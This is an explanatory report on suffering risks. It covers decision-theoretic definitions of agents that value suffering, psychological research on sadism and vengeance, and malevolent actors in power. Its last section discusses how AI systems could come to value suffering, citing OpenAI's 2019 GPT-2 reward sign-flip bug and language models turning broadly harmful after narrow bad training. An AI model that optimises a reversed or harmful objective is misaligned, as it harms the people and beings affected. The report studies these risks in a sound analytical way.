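# Suffering risks and utility functions that value suffering: the conflict with human flourishing

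## What is a suffering risk, and what does it mean to value suffering?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The idea grew out of longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to beings in the far future when deciding what to do now. Two small research organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, focus mainly on s-risks. Most writing about the far future is about whether humanity will survive, while the literature on s-risks is about what life would be like if it does and who might suffer, such as animals or, if software can feel anything, digital minds.

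Many s-risks would come about without anyone wanting them, but the most direct cause would be a powerful agent that wants suffering for its own sake. The interests of such an agent seem exactly opposed to those of everyone who wants lives to go well, with each side losing what the other gains. Whether they are depends on what it means to want suffering, which takes a little decision theory to explain.

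### How much suffering counts

The usual definition comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who in 2016 described s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) adopts this wording and explains that by "significant" they meant significant relative to expected future suffering. That expectation is an average over all the ways the future might go, weighted by probability, and it includes only suffering that life from Earth may have some control over.

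The amount of suffering an event causes is therefore not enough to make it an s-risk. Suppose the expected suffering of the future is a million times all the suffering in Earth's past. An event that added as much suffering as Earth's entire past would be worse than anything that has ever happened, but it would not be an s-risk, because it would increase the expected total by only a millionth. The relative reading is meant to ensure that anyone whose main aim is to reduce suffering has reason to care about every s-risk that people can do something about. Its drawback is that whether an event counts depends on a forecast of everything else, so two people who agree on every detail of the event can disagree about whether it is an s-risk.

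Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a fixed baseline instead. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that would far exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. This definition is easier to apply, and the two definitions agree on most of the scenarios in the literature. Nothing that has already happened qualifies under either one. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, but Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has come true. To qualify, suffering would have to exceed its current level by several orders of magnitude.

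Suffering on this scale is conceivable only because populations could grow enormously. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates on which a single star could support 10^25 minds and humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a million of the minds around one such star led a wretched life, that would be 10^19 minds, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. The figures are speculative, and they assume that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. But people who expect a mostly happy future can still worry about s-risks, because in a population that large, even a tiny unhappy fraction would suffer more than everyone in history so far.

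### Extinction, survival and fates worse than death

An s-risk is easy to confuse with an existential risk. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent and irreversible destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one way this can happen. Both extinction and survival can occur with or without vast suffering, which gives four cases.

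| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | An AI system kills everyone and then simulates countless alien civilisations whose inhabitants suffer | A dictatorship spreads to other stars and keeps most of its subjects in torment |
| **No vast suffering** | An AI system kills everyone quickly and leaves nothing behind that can feel | An AI system keeps humans as comfortable pets with no say in their future |

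The pets have lost their potential, so their situation is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. A good future belongs in the same cell because it also combines survival with the absence of vast suffering. The upper right cell is just as mixed. Alongside the dictatorship, it includes a civilisation of 10^35 happy people and 10^25 miserable ones, where only one person in ten billion is unhappy.

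Sotala and Gloor define three grades of outcome to distinguish such cases. In an astronomical suffering outcome, the suffering of some fraction of the population at some time far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones at some time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber mostly happy ones across all the lives that will ever exist. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering at equal weight, might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with a much larger amount of happiness, but would reject a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances.

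Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses another term, "hyperexistential", for the risk of an AI system whose outcome is "worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". The paperclips stand for any worthless thing that a powerful system with a pointless goal might make. The idea that an individual can suffer a fate worse than death is familiar, and Sotala and Gloor cite some evidence for it. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority rated dependence on a feeding tube, incontinence or confinement to bed as worse than death. The patients were judging conditions they anticipated, so their ratings are weaker evidence than those of people who live with them. Sotala and Gloor add that where euthanasia is legal, some people in such conditions choose it.

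Hyperexistential risks and s-risks overlap heavily but are not the same. If a machine tortured everyone now on Earth for a century and then let them all die, most people would call that worse than a quick death for all, so the risk of it is hyperexistential. It is not an s-risk, though, because the suffering of eight billion people over one century is small on a cosmic scale. The civilisation with 10^25 miserable members among 10^35 happy ones does meet the definition of an s-risk, but many people would prefer it to universal death. Some writers treat every s-risk as hyperexistential, which is true only if they mean the worst cases or believe that no amount of happiness can make up for such misery.

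Yudkowsky thinks few of the goals a powerful AI system might have would lead to a hyperexistential catastrophe. Most simple goals would merely get everyone killed. To do worse, the system would have to want, or at least single out, the particular states of the world that people dread. This argument fits deliberate cruelty better than it fits his own definition, which covers outcomes regardless of motive. A system that used enormous numbers of suffering minds as labour could produce an outcome worse than everyone dying without singling out suffering.

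### By-product, intention and nature

Baumann sorts s-risks by cause into incidental ones (such as suffering from the use of cheap labour), agential ones (such as cruelty) and natural ones. DiGiovanni uses the same scheme.

An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to reach some goal happens to involve a lot of suffering. The agents responsible either do not care about the suffering or would prefer a painless method but will not accept a less efficient one. Factory farming has this structure on a smaller scale, and so, in DiGiovanni's view, did much of slavery, because the slaveholders wanted labour and gave no moral weight to the people they enslaved. Baumann suggests several ways this could happen on a cosmic scale. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so artificial learners might also learn faster with some equivalent of it. A civilisation might run detailed simulations of minds,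 for research or to predict what rivals will do, and the simulated minds might suffer. Violent games could also cause suffering if their characters were able to feel.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and if such life were common on other planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the result as an incidental s-risk, although the animals' lives would be the same. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types, partly because nobody has seen any sign of alien life.

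An s-risk is agential if someone intends the harm. Baumann's examples are sadism, hatred between groups and the wish for vengeance, and he observes that war tends to strengthen all three together. He and DiGiovanni also include cases where one side in a conflict threatens to cause something horrible to make the other side yield. The side making the threat may not want the suffering, and may even dread having to carry out the threat, but it would still be causing the suffering deliberately, as a means. From here on, this report discusses agential s-risks, especially those from an agent that values suffering as an end.

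All these scenarios are informed guesses, as Baumann says of his own list. He thinks his list might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from sources nobody has thought of.

### Preferences as numbers

Economists and decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A humane agent prefers a flourishing world to an empty one, and an empty world to a hell. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do 1000, 2 and 1. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the agent considers the empty world nearly as good as the flourishing one or nearly as bad as the hell.

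Gambles supply the missing information. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that economists of the 1930s and 1940s had rebuilt their subject on preferences alone, and seemed to have eliminated utility as a measurable quantity, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought it back. They proposed assigning a number to each outcome and valuing an uncertain prospect by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

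We can then infer an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose we assign the flourishing world a utility of 1 and the hell a utility of 0. The humane agent must choose between the empty world for certain and a gamble that yields the flourishing world with probability $p$ and the hell otherwise. It takes the gamble if $p is high enough and refuses if $p$ is low. If it is indifferent at $p = 0.9$, the empty world must have the same utility as the gamble, which is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the formalism works whether the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence supports.

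The method assumes that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, they must not be circular, and there must be some $p$ below 1 at which the agent is indifferent. An agent that refuses every gamble with any chance of hell has no such $p$, so no utility function of this kind represents its preferences.

The choice of 1 and 0 as end points was arbitrary. Anyone may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, much as one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, and the new function

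$$U' = aU + b, \quad a > 0$$

will rank every outcome and every gamble exactly as before. With $a = 100$ and $b = -90$ the flourishing world gets 10, the empty world 0 and the hell −90. The gamble at $p = 0.9$ now has an expected utility of $9 - 9 = 0$, which again matches the empty world. What survives the conversion is the ratio between differences. On both scales the step from the hell to the empty world is nine times as large as the step from the empty world to the flourishing one. The zero point does not survive, and neither does the sign of any single number. Multiplication by a negative constant is a different matter, because it turns every preference upside down.

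It follows that to say an agent "positively values suffering" cannot mean that it assigns suffering a number above zero. The humane agent could give the hell a utility of +1000, as long as the other two worlds got more in the right proportion, and it would be as humane as before. A torturer could have a utility function with nothing but negative numbers in it. The statement has to be about preference. Write $s$ for the amount of suffering in an outcome and $z$ for everything else about it. An agent values suffering if, of two outcomes with the same $z$, it prefers the one with the larger $s$:

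$$U(s', z) > U(s, z) \quad \text{whenever } s' > s.$$

To tell whether an agent values suffering itself, we have to compare worlds with the same $z$. Suppose a king works thousands of people to death on a monument, and prefers a world with the monument and the misery to a world with neither. That shows only that he wants the monument. If he doesn't mind whether the same monument comes with or without the misery, suffering has no place in his utility function.

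The definition doesn't specify how much the agent cares about suffering. Let $P$ be the number of paperclips and consider an agent with the utility function $U = P + 0.01s$. It values suffering, but it will not give up a single paperclip for less than 100 units of it. Utility also doesn't have to be proportional to the amount of suffering. An agent whose utility is the square root of $s$ prefers 100 units of suffering for certain (utility 10) to an even chance of 300 units or none (expected utility about 8.7). An agent whose utility is $s$ prefers the gamble, since half of 300 is more than 100. Both agents want as much suffering as they can get, but they would behave quite differently in a negotiation where the alternative to a deal is a risky fight.

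Each utility function has its own arbitrary scale, so adding or comparing the utilities of different agents requires a further assumption about how their scales relate. Suppose a torturer's utility rises by 50 and the victim's falls by 10. This does not show that the torturer gains more than the victim loses, because dividing all the torturer's utilities by ten would describe the same preferences equally well and make the rise 5.

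### What flourishing consists in

The other party to the conflict is an agent with a flourishing objective, a utility function that rises as lives go well and falls with suffering. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) introduces well-being as what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to things like wealth, which are good for what they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into the three standard groups: hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils what the person wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, often said to include friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they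 want or enjoy them.

The three theories can disagree about the same life. A man might die content, believing that his children are prospering when they are in fact destitute. According to hedonism, his false belief made his life no worse, since his life felt as good as it would have if the belief had been true. On a desire theory, his life went worse because one of his deepest wishes was unfulfilled. On an objective list theory, it went worse if knowledge is on the list. This three-way division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader classification of the theories.

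Much of this dispute need not be settled to understand the conflict between a suffering-valuing agent and human flourishing. Sotala and Gloor point out that minds in enormous suffering are unlikely to be flourishing on any of these accounts. They feel terrible, they want above all for the suffering to stop, and they probably have few of the goods that anyone would put on a list of what makes a life good. The dispute matters more for milder outcomes, such as a world of contented minds living in an illusion.

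The phrase "flourishing objective" also leaves open how many good lives it takes to outweigh a given number of bad ones. For a classical utilitarian, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Someone with a more suffering-focused view may think that outweighing the same misery takes far more happiness, or that no amount would be enough. All of these people prefer less suffering when nothing else is at stake, but they will disagree about when a chance of a wonderful outcome justifies a risk of extreme suffering.

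### Indifference, sadism, spite and retribution

Agents that cause suffering can want different things, as four possible governors of the same prison in winter illustrate. The indifferent governor leaves the heating off because fuel costs money, and if fuel were free he would not care whether it was on. The sadistic governor pays extra to keep the cells cold because he wants the inmates to be miserable, and if they came to enjoy the cold he would try something else. The spiteful governor finds out what the inmates want and thwarts it. If an inmate asks him to keep some letters for a daughter, he burns them, and he would do so even if the inmate would never find out. The retributive governor heats the cell of a man he believes innocent and leaves the guilty to freeze because he thinks they deserve it, and he would do so even if no one outside heard of it and it deterred nobody.

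Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering" in a given context. The word "intrinsic" excludes the indifferent governor and a torturer who only wants information. The definition is wider than everyday usage. It includes someone who grimly wants an enemy to suffer and finds it fair when it happens, even if they don't enjoy it. It also covers both unconditional preferences and those that depend on a belief, such as that the victim deserves to suffer. A willingness to give up time or effort to make someone else suffer is fair evidence of such a preference. *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants with sadistic traits put in extra time and energy to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

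Spite, unlike sadism, is directed at people's preferences rather than their feelings. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Such an agent may be hostile to everyone, to a particular group, or only to those who have wronged it. Buhler compares the difference between sadism and spite to the difference between hedonistic utilitarians, who care about how people feel, and preference utilitarians, who care about whether people get what they want. Sadism and spite reverse these two concerns, respectively.

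Spite and sadism often occur together in practice. A diner who loudly praises his steak to upset a vegetarian at the table wants to violate her wishes because doing so will make her feel bad. Buhler calls this spiteful sadism and suspects that most human spite is of this kind. The burned letters are a case of spite without sadism, since the inmate never finds out and so does not suffer from it. For sadism without spite, Buhler suggests a sadist who hurts consenting people and finds their pain just as appealing even though it violates no one's wishes. If the consenting person enjoys the pain, however, it is doubtful that there is any suffering for the sadist to value. The example works better with a volunteer who strongly dislikes the pain but agrees to it for money.

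Macé and colleagues list retribution as a form of spite, while Buhler treats the wish for deserved suffering as a conditional form of sadism. These views are mostly compatible, because retributive agents can want different things for the wrongdoer. An agent that wants him to be in pain is a sadist in Buhler's sense, while one that wants his plans to fail, whatever he feels about it, is spiteful. An agent that punishes only to discourage further offences is neither. But DiGiovanni notes that many people believe those who violate basic norms deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require.

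These distinctions affect which traits we should want in an agent. Buhler observes that some spite may be useful, because an agent that never retaliates invites bullying, while sadism has no comparable justification. Macé and colleagues likewise want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, but say that such punishment is difficult to distinguish from a desire to cause harm for its own sake.

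The condition in a conditional preference can also make a large practical difference. Most retributive people would rank a world without crime highest, a world in which criminals suffer for their crimes second, and a world in which criminals go unpunished last. Someone with that ranking would not object to a peaceful and happy future, since no one in it deserves to suffer. An agent that ranked the second world above the first would also want only the guilty to suffer, but it would have a reason to make sure that many people were guilty.

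## Do people value suffering for its own sake?

Much of the cruelty in history served some further purpose, such as getting a confession or making conquered people obey. To find out whether anyone wants suffering for its own sake, psychologists have set up situations in which hurting someone brings no other reward and sometimes takes effort.

### Experiments with bugs and noise

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments of this kind on psychology students. The experiments tested whether "everyday sadism", the enjoyment of cruelty by apparently normal people, explains behaviour that three better-known traits do not. The three traits, which psychologists call the Dark Triad, are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness together with impulsive, antisocial behaviour).

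In the first experiment, 71 students had to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Those who chose to kill were given a coffee grinder and three pill bugs in cups labelled with names. The grinder made crunching sounds, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and as many chose to help. After the researchers controlled for the Dark Triad, gender and fear of bugs, each standard deviation increase in sadism score was associated with roughly double the odds of a crueller choice. High scorers who took part in the killing also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who had picked another job. Low scorers showed no such difference.

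The result about choices is fragile. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. When the researchers left gender and fear of bugs out of the analysis, that figure rose to 10%, above the customary 5% limit.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent they believed was in another room. In each round, each player chose how loud a blast of white noise to give the other if they won, and the opponent always chose none. The researchers rigged the game so that every student won six of the eight rounds. In the group of 32 students who could deliver their blasts immediately, sadism and psychopathy both predicted harsher blasts. The other 39 had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text before they could deliver a blast, but they were free to skip both. In this group, the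 number of times a student did the counting had a correlation of 0.40 with sadism (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), 0.22 with psychopathy, and close to zero with the other two traits.

Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but their data support a weaker conclusion. When they entered all four traits into one analysis, chance alone would have produced a result at least as strong as the one for sadism 8% of the time. In a group of 39, the gap between correlations of 0.40 and 0.22 is also weak evidence of a real difference.

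Larger studies with related methods had similar results. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* reports eight studies with 2,255 participants, in which people with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them. General aggressiveness, impulsivity and the other dark traits did not account for the link. Sadistic participants felt better while being aggressive, and this pleasure explained much of their extra aggression, but their mood tended to get worse afterwards.

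However, Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, sorted the items of the common sadism questionnaires into four components and expected them to predict aggression in an online task where the aggressive move was to steal from the other player. None of them did, though the link for one component varied with the version of the task. Two facets of psychopathy, egocentricity and antisocial tendencies, did predict stealing. Taking points from a stranger may be too mild to interest a sadist, but the same could be true of many laboratory tasks. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review of recent research, also observe that people who score high on sadism scales do not always behave like sadists.

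### What a high score means

Most of what psychologists know about sadism comes from questionnaires, which typically ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt" or "I never get tired of pushing people around". According to Lobbestael and colleagues, around 7% of students in these studies report some everyday sadism, and the true figure may be higher because few people like to admit to it. But the scores form a continuum with no natural cutoff, so any such percentage depends on where researchers set one.

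Answers to single questions can look more alarming. Moshagen and colleagues have published the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire about dark traits in general. Almost 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. The words "some people" can lead respondents to think of someone who has wronged them, and the prospect of hell does not deter those who do not believe in it, so the result does not show that one person in six is a sadist in the everyday sense. Still, the answer expresses a wish for someone's suffering, which counts as sadism in the wide sense that includes vengeance.

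Buhler objects that much of what looks like sadism has other motives. People who enjoy a bullfight may be thrilled by the matador's skill and not care about the bull. They might be just as happy with an equally good spectacle using a robot bull that felt no pain. Some questionnaire items also fail to separate sadism from other motives. Excitement at watching a fist fight could be a taste for action, and someone who agrees that he has "humiliated others to keep them in line" is reporting that he wanted obedience. A scale that mixes such items with "I enjoy hurting people" will give high scores to some people who don't want anyone to suffer.

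Research on boredom supports the thrill-seeking explanation. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes an experiment in which 129 people sat in a cubicle with three maggots and a coffee grinder, again a harmless one, while watching either a 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Only 13 of them put maggots through the grinder, and 12 of those were watching the waterfall. In later experiments, people could cut a stranger's pay. When cutting it was the only change they could make, bored people cut more than those who were not bored, even if they had the lowest possible sadism scores. Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, who reported these results in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, found that a desire for excitement and novelty accounted for the effect of boredom.

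In another version of the pay experiment, participants could either raise or lower the stranger's pay, and boredom led to more cuts only among people who already scored high on sadism. Raising someone's pay relieves boredom about as well as cutting their pay, so a wish for something to do does not explain why these people chose to harm.

The other possible explanation is a lack of empathy. In *Psychopathy subfactors distinctively predispose to dispositional and state-level of sadistic pleasure*, Lobbestael, van Teffelen and Baumeister (2020) had 120 men go through the bug-grinding procedure and found that coldheartedness was the part of psychopathy most strongly related to pleasure at the apparent killing. Coldhearted men also felt less guilt. The researchers admit that their procedure may have suggested to participants that they ought to grind at least some bugs. Coldness can explain why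 killing doesn't upset someone, but it does not by itself explain why he would enjoy it. And in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people who scored higher on a measure of "affective sadism" reported more positive feelings about descriptions of emotional harm, and more willingness to do similar harm, even with empathy held constant.

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* found that sadistic participants enjoyed their aggression only to the extent that they thought the target had suffered. This finding holds up best against Buhler's objection, because someone who only wanted excitement, or who was indifferent to the victim, would have had no reason to care whether the target suffered. Some behaviour outside the laboratory is also difficult to explain without sadism. Some people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy to try to trigger seizures, and some children torment a brother or sister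 at home, where there is no audience to impress.

Some people do seem to want others to suffer for no further practical purpose. Whether they value suffering in the sense that matters for s-risks is less clear. The experiments show that people enjoy believing that someone is suffering, but not that these people would prefer a world with more suffering if they never heard of it. Someone who wants the pleasure of watching pain might be content with a few victims or a convincing fake, much as the students in the bug experiment were content with a grinder that didn't actually grind the bugs. An agent whose utility rises with the amount of suffering would reject the fake and always want more victims. Nobody has tested which description fits human sadists better, because a test would have to let them cause suffering that they could never observe or even think about again.

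### The wish to see wrongdoers suffer

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think an unconditional wish to do others great harm is rare among humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. But in the 2021 wave of a long-running German household survey, about 12% of respondents agreed at least slightly, on a seven-point scale, that they take revenge after suffering a serious wrong.

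Punishment discourages offenders from reoffending and warns others, but people also punish when it cannot affect future behaviour, so these practical benefits cannot be their only reason. A 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues reports that people deciding how severe a punishment should be pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for security.

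People who take revenge in these games don't necessarily want the other player to suffer. Their revenge usually makes the other player lose some money, and they may want to even out an unfair result or show that they object to it. If an apology and a refund would satisfy them just as well, suffering wasn't their aim. The experiments with strangers provide stronger evidence against deterrence as the conscious motive than for any particular alternative.

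Approval of eternal punishment is a purer case. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment. The threat of hell might deter sin, but once nobody is left to deter, continuing the torment can't serve that purpose. Anyone who still thinks it just must think the suffering fitting in itself. Many people believe in hell without wishing anyone in it. Those who do approve of it have a preference that reaches much further than the laboratory sadist's, because it covers every sinner who will ever exist, sets no limit on how long they suffer, and doesn't require the believer to watch.

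### Why such motives might have evolved

Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce, so it is not obvious why it would produce people who want others to suffer, rather than people who hurt others only when they benefit from it. The most developed explanation is based on deterrence.

Suppose a herder owns a cow worth 10 to him and to a thief. If the thief takes it, the herder can't get it back, but he can burn down the thief's hut, which would cost the thief 15 and the herder 4. A herder who cares only about his wealth won't do this, because revenge would only add a loss of 4 to the loss of 10. The thief can foresee this, so he steals the cow. But if the herder is vengeful and values the thief's misery at more than 4, he would burn the hut, leaving the thief 5 worse off than if he hadn't stolen the cow. The thief therefore leaves the cow alone, and the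 herder keeps it without having to burn the hut.

Vengefulness deters the thief only if he knows the herder is vengeful. If he doesn't, the herder loses the cow and then another 4 taking revenge. A real wish for revenge also persists when revenge is useless, which would explain why people punish strangers in laboratory games. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that disproportionate vengeance may be a motive of this kind misfiring outside the circumstances that favoured it.

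Deterrence does not explain cruelty to people who have done nothing. The usual hypotheses about such cruelty involve competition. Within a group, someone who likes to frighten and humiliate others may get more food and mates because rivals give way to him. His readiness to fight even when he could be badly hurt can also show rivals that he is not worth challenging. Between groups, hatred of outsiders might have helped men fight for territory and for access to the other group's women. It might also have helped their relatives, who share many of their genes, while harming strangers who do not. Hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large part in historical genocides, so it is perhaps the best documented way that ordinary people come to want others harmed.

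These explanations are all easy to construct after the fact and hard to test, and they fit some cases badly. A man who kidnaps a stranger and tortures him in secret gains no reputation, rank or territory by it. Buhler suggests that an appetite that once served such purposes now sometimes arises in situations people did not evolve to deal with. If so, a person can really want others to suffer even when their suffering serves none of those purposes, although the desire arose only because hurting people was once useful.

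### Sadists in power

Ordinary sadists can't cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that a few might one day be able to. They define malevolence as the Dark Triad together with sadism. Several dictators involved in some of history's worst catastrophes seem to have had these traits. Their power was limited because they depended on soldiers and officials who could disobey, and because they eventually died. A ruler who controlled very advanced AI might need far fewer willing helpers and might be able to fix his values in place permanently, so what he wanted would matter a great deal.

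The argument depends on malevolent people being reasonably common among those who reach power. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults, mostly from Western countries, and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy (uncertainty range 1.6% to 7.9%). The estimate was 1.2% with a stricter instrument that gives more weight to criminal behaviour, and 12.9% among managers and other professionals. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short questionnaire about dark traits to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that politics attracts people with dark traits, because students differ from politicians in age and much else, and a careful politician would have reason to give flattering answers about themselves.

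Dark traits can both help and hinder a career. Narcissists tend to want high positions and make a good first impression, but they may lose support once people get to know them. Machiavellians plan far ahead. The callous side of psychopathy makes people fearless and good at manipulation, whereas the impulsive side is associated with prison and homelessness. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found that corporate psychopaths worked badly in teams and got poor ratings from subordinates, but communicated well and sometimes impressed their superiors. The dangerous combination is callousness without impulsiveness, and researchers don't know how common it is. Chaotic times probably favour people with this combination, since frightened people may prefer a ruthless leader.

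Even a rare trait can matter if enough people hold power in succession. Suppose that 2% of the candidates for some office are malevolent and that each of them is three times as likely to get it as anyone else. They will hold it about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten successive holders is malevolent is about 45%. For most offices this would be bad but temporary, because the next holder could repair some of the damage. But if a malevolent holder could make his rule permanent, nobody would replace him and repair it.

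However, these figures are mostly about psychopathy and narcissism, and the people they describe mainly fail to care about others. A ruler of that kind might permit suffering on a huge scale if it was profitable, which would be an incidental s-risk. It would be an agential s-risk only if he wanted the suffering, and there is little evidence that sadism itself helps anyone gain power. Early studies linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but that link may only reflect sadism's overlap with the other dark traits.

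A cruel ruler doesn't have to think of himself as cruel. People with dark traits can have sincere moral convictions. Stalin, for example, risked prison and his life for communism before he came to power. A leader who enjoyed cruelty and believed that his enemies deserved to suffer would be more worrying than either a private sadist or a mild believer in retribution. The belief would give him a reason to hurt people he would never see and help him recruit others.

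### Remedies and two doubts

Some proposed remedies focus on the people who seek power. Althaus and Baumann want to advance what they call the science of malevolence, in particular by developing tests that clever subjects cannot cheat. Existing questionnaires are almost useless for identifying malevolent people, who have every reason to lie and may be good at it. Better tests could help to screen candidates for very powerful positions, but most of the people they flag could be harmless. If 10 in 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test detects 9 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, then 99 of the 108 people it flags will be harmless. A test like that could justify a closer look at someone's past but not a ban from office, and a ruthless government could use it as a pretext to exclude its opponents.

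Other remedies assume that some malevolent people will get through. Organisations can divide power so that no single person can do too much damage. They can also check the backgrounds of senior appointees, and whistleblowers will come forward more readily if someone pays their legal costs. Investigative journalists can look into people who are about to become very powerful, even if nobody suspects them of anything. According to *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Althaus and Baumann also consider how people might, much further in the future, use genetic enhancement or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) to select against malevolent traits. Whoever controlled the selection would have great power over future minds, so this remedy could do great harm if that person were malevolent.

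Buhler doubts whether trying to reduce the influence of sadism will succeed, and whether success would reduce s-risks. The first doubt is about publicity. It already seems very unlikely that anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, and campaigns or even research papers about the possibility might give someone the idea or spread the values they warn of. Publicity could also persuade people with sadistic tendencies to resist them. Buhler proposes looking at historical data on whether sadism and similar traits became more common after they became well known, but has no answer yet. Some remedies carry much less of this risk than others. Constitutional limits on power and protection for whistleblowers also help against corruption and ordinary tyranny, so supporters can argue for them without mentioning astronomical suffering, whereas a public programme to screen leaders for sadism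 would be hard to run without discussing sadism.

The second doubt would remain even if an intervention worked perfectly. Sadism may go together with traits that make agents less likely to survive or to keep control of the far future. A cruel and reckless ruler might start a war that destroys civilisation. If he never comes to power, there may be more agents later who could come into conflict or cause suffering as a by-product. The intervention might also have harmful side effects that nobody has thought of. The concern about survival applies equally to preventing pandemics or nuclear war, since any measure that helps civilisation survive leaves more room for things to go wrong later. Someone who values a good future as well as the absence of suffering can weigh the large benefit of survival against that risk. The doubt is serious for someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and settling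 it would require an estimate of how much suffering a surviving civilisation would cause without sadists.

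## Could an AI system come to value suffering?

Natural selection seems to have left some people with a wish to see others suffer. An AI system gets its goals from its design and training, so it would acquire such a wish only by accident, unless a sadist built it in on purpose. A coding error could make a system pursue the opposite of a good objective, or training could reward it for harming others. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have also become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, though researchers disagree about why.

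### A flipped sign at OpenAI

A single misplaced minus sign in a program's code can reverse every preference in a utility function, an error called sign inversion. This happened at OpenAI in 2019 during work on GPT-2, an early language model.

OpenAI researchers wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a style that people liked. Human raters judged sample continuations, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating served as GPT-2's reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of this reward. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

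The output was obscene, but it was still fluent English, which takes some explaining. Training a language model on a reward with no other constraint tends to produce incoherent text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from natural writing. The quantity to maximise was

$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $\rho$ is the original language model and $\pi$ is the model in training. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to different texts have moved from those of $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language and so leads to gibberish. But the same bug, OpenAI explains, also flipped the sign of the penalty. The account is brief, but it makes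 sense if the penalty's sign changed twice, once by itself and once along with everything else, and so ended up where it started. GPT-2 was then maximising $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which favours the worst-rated text that still reads naturally.

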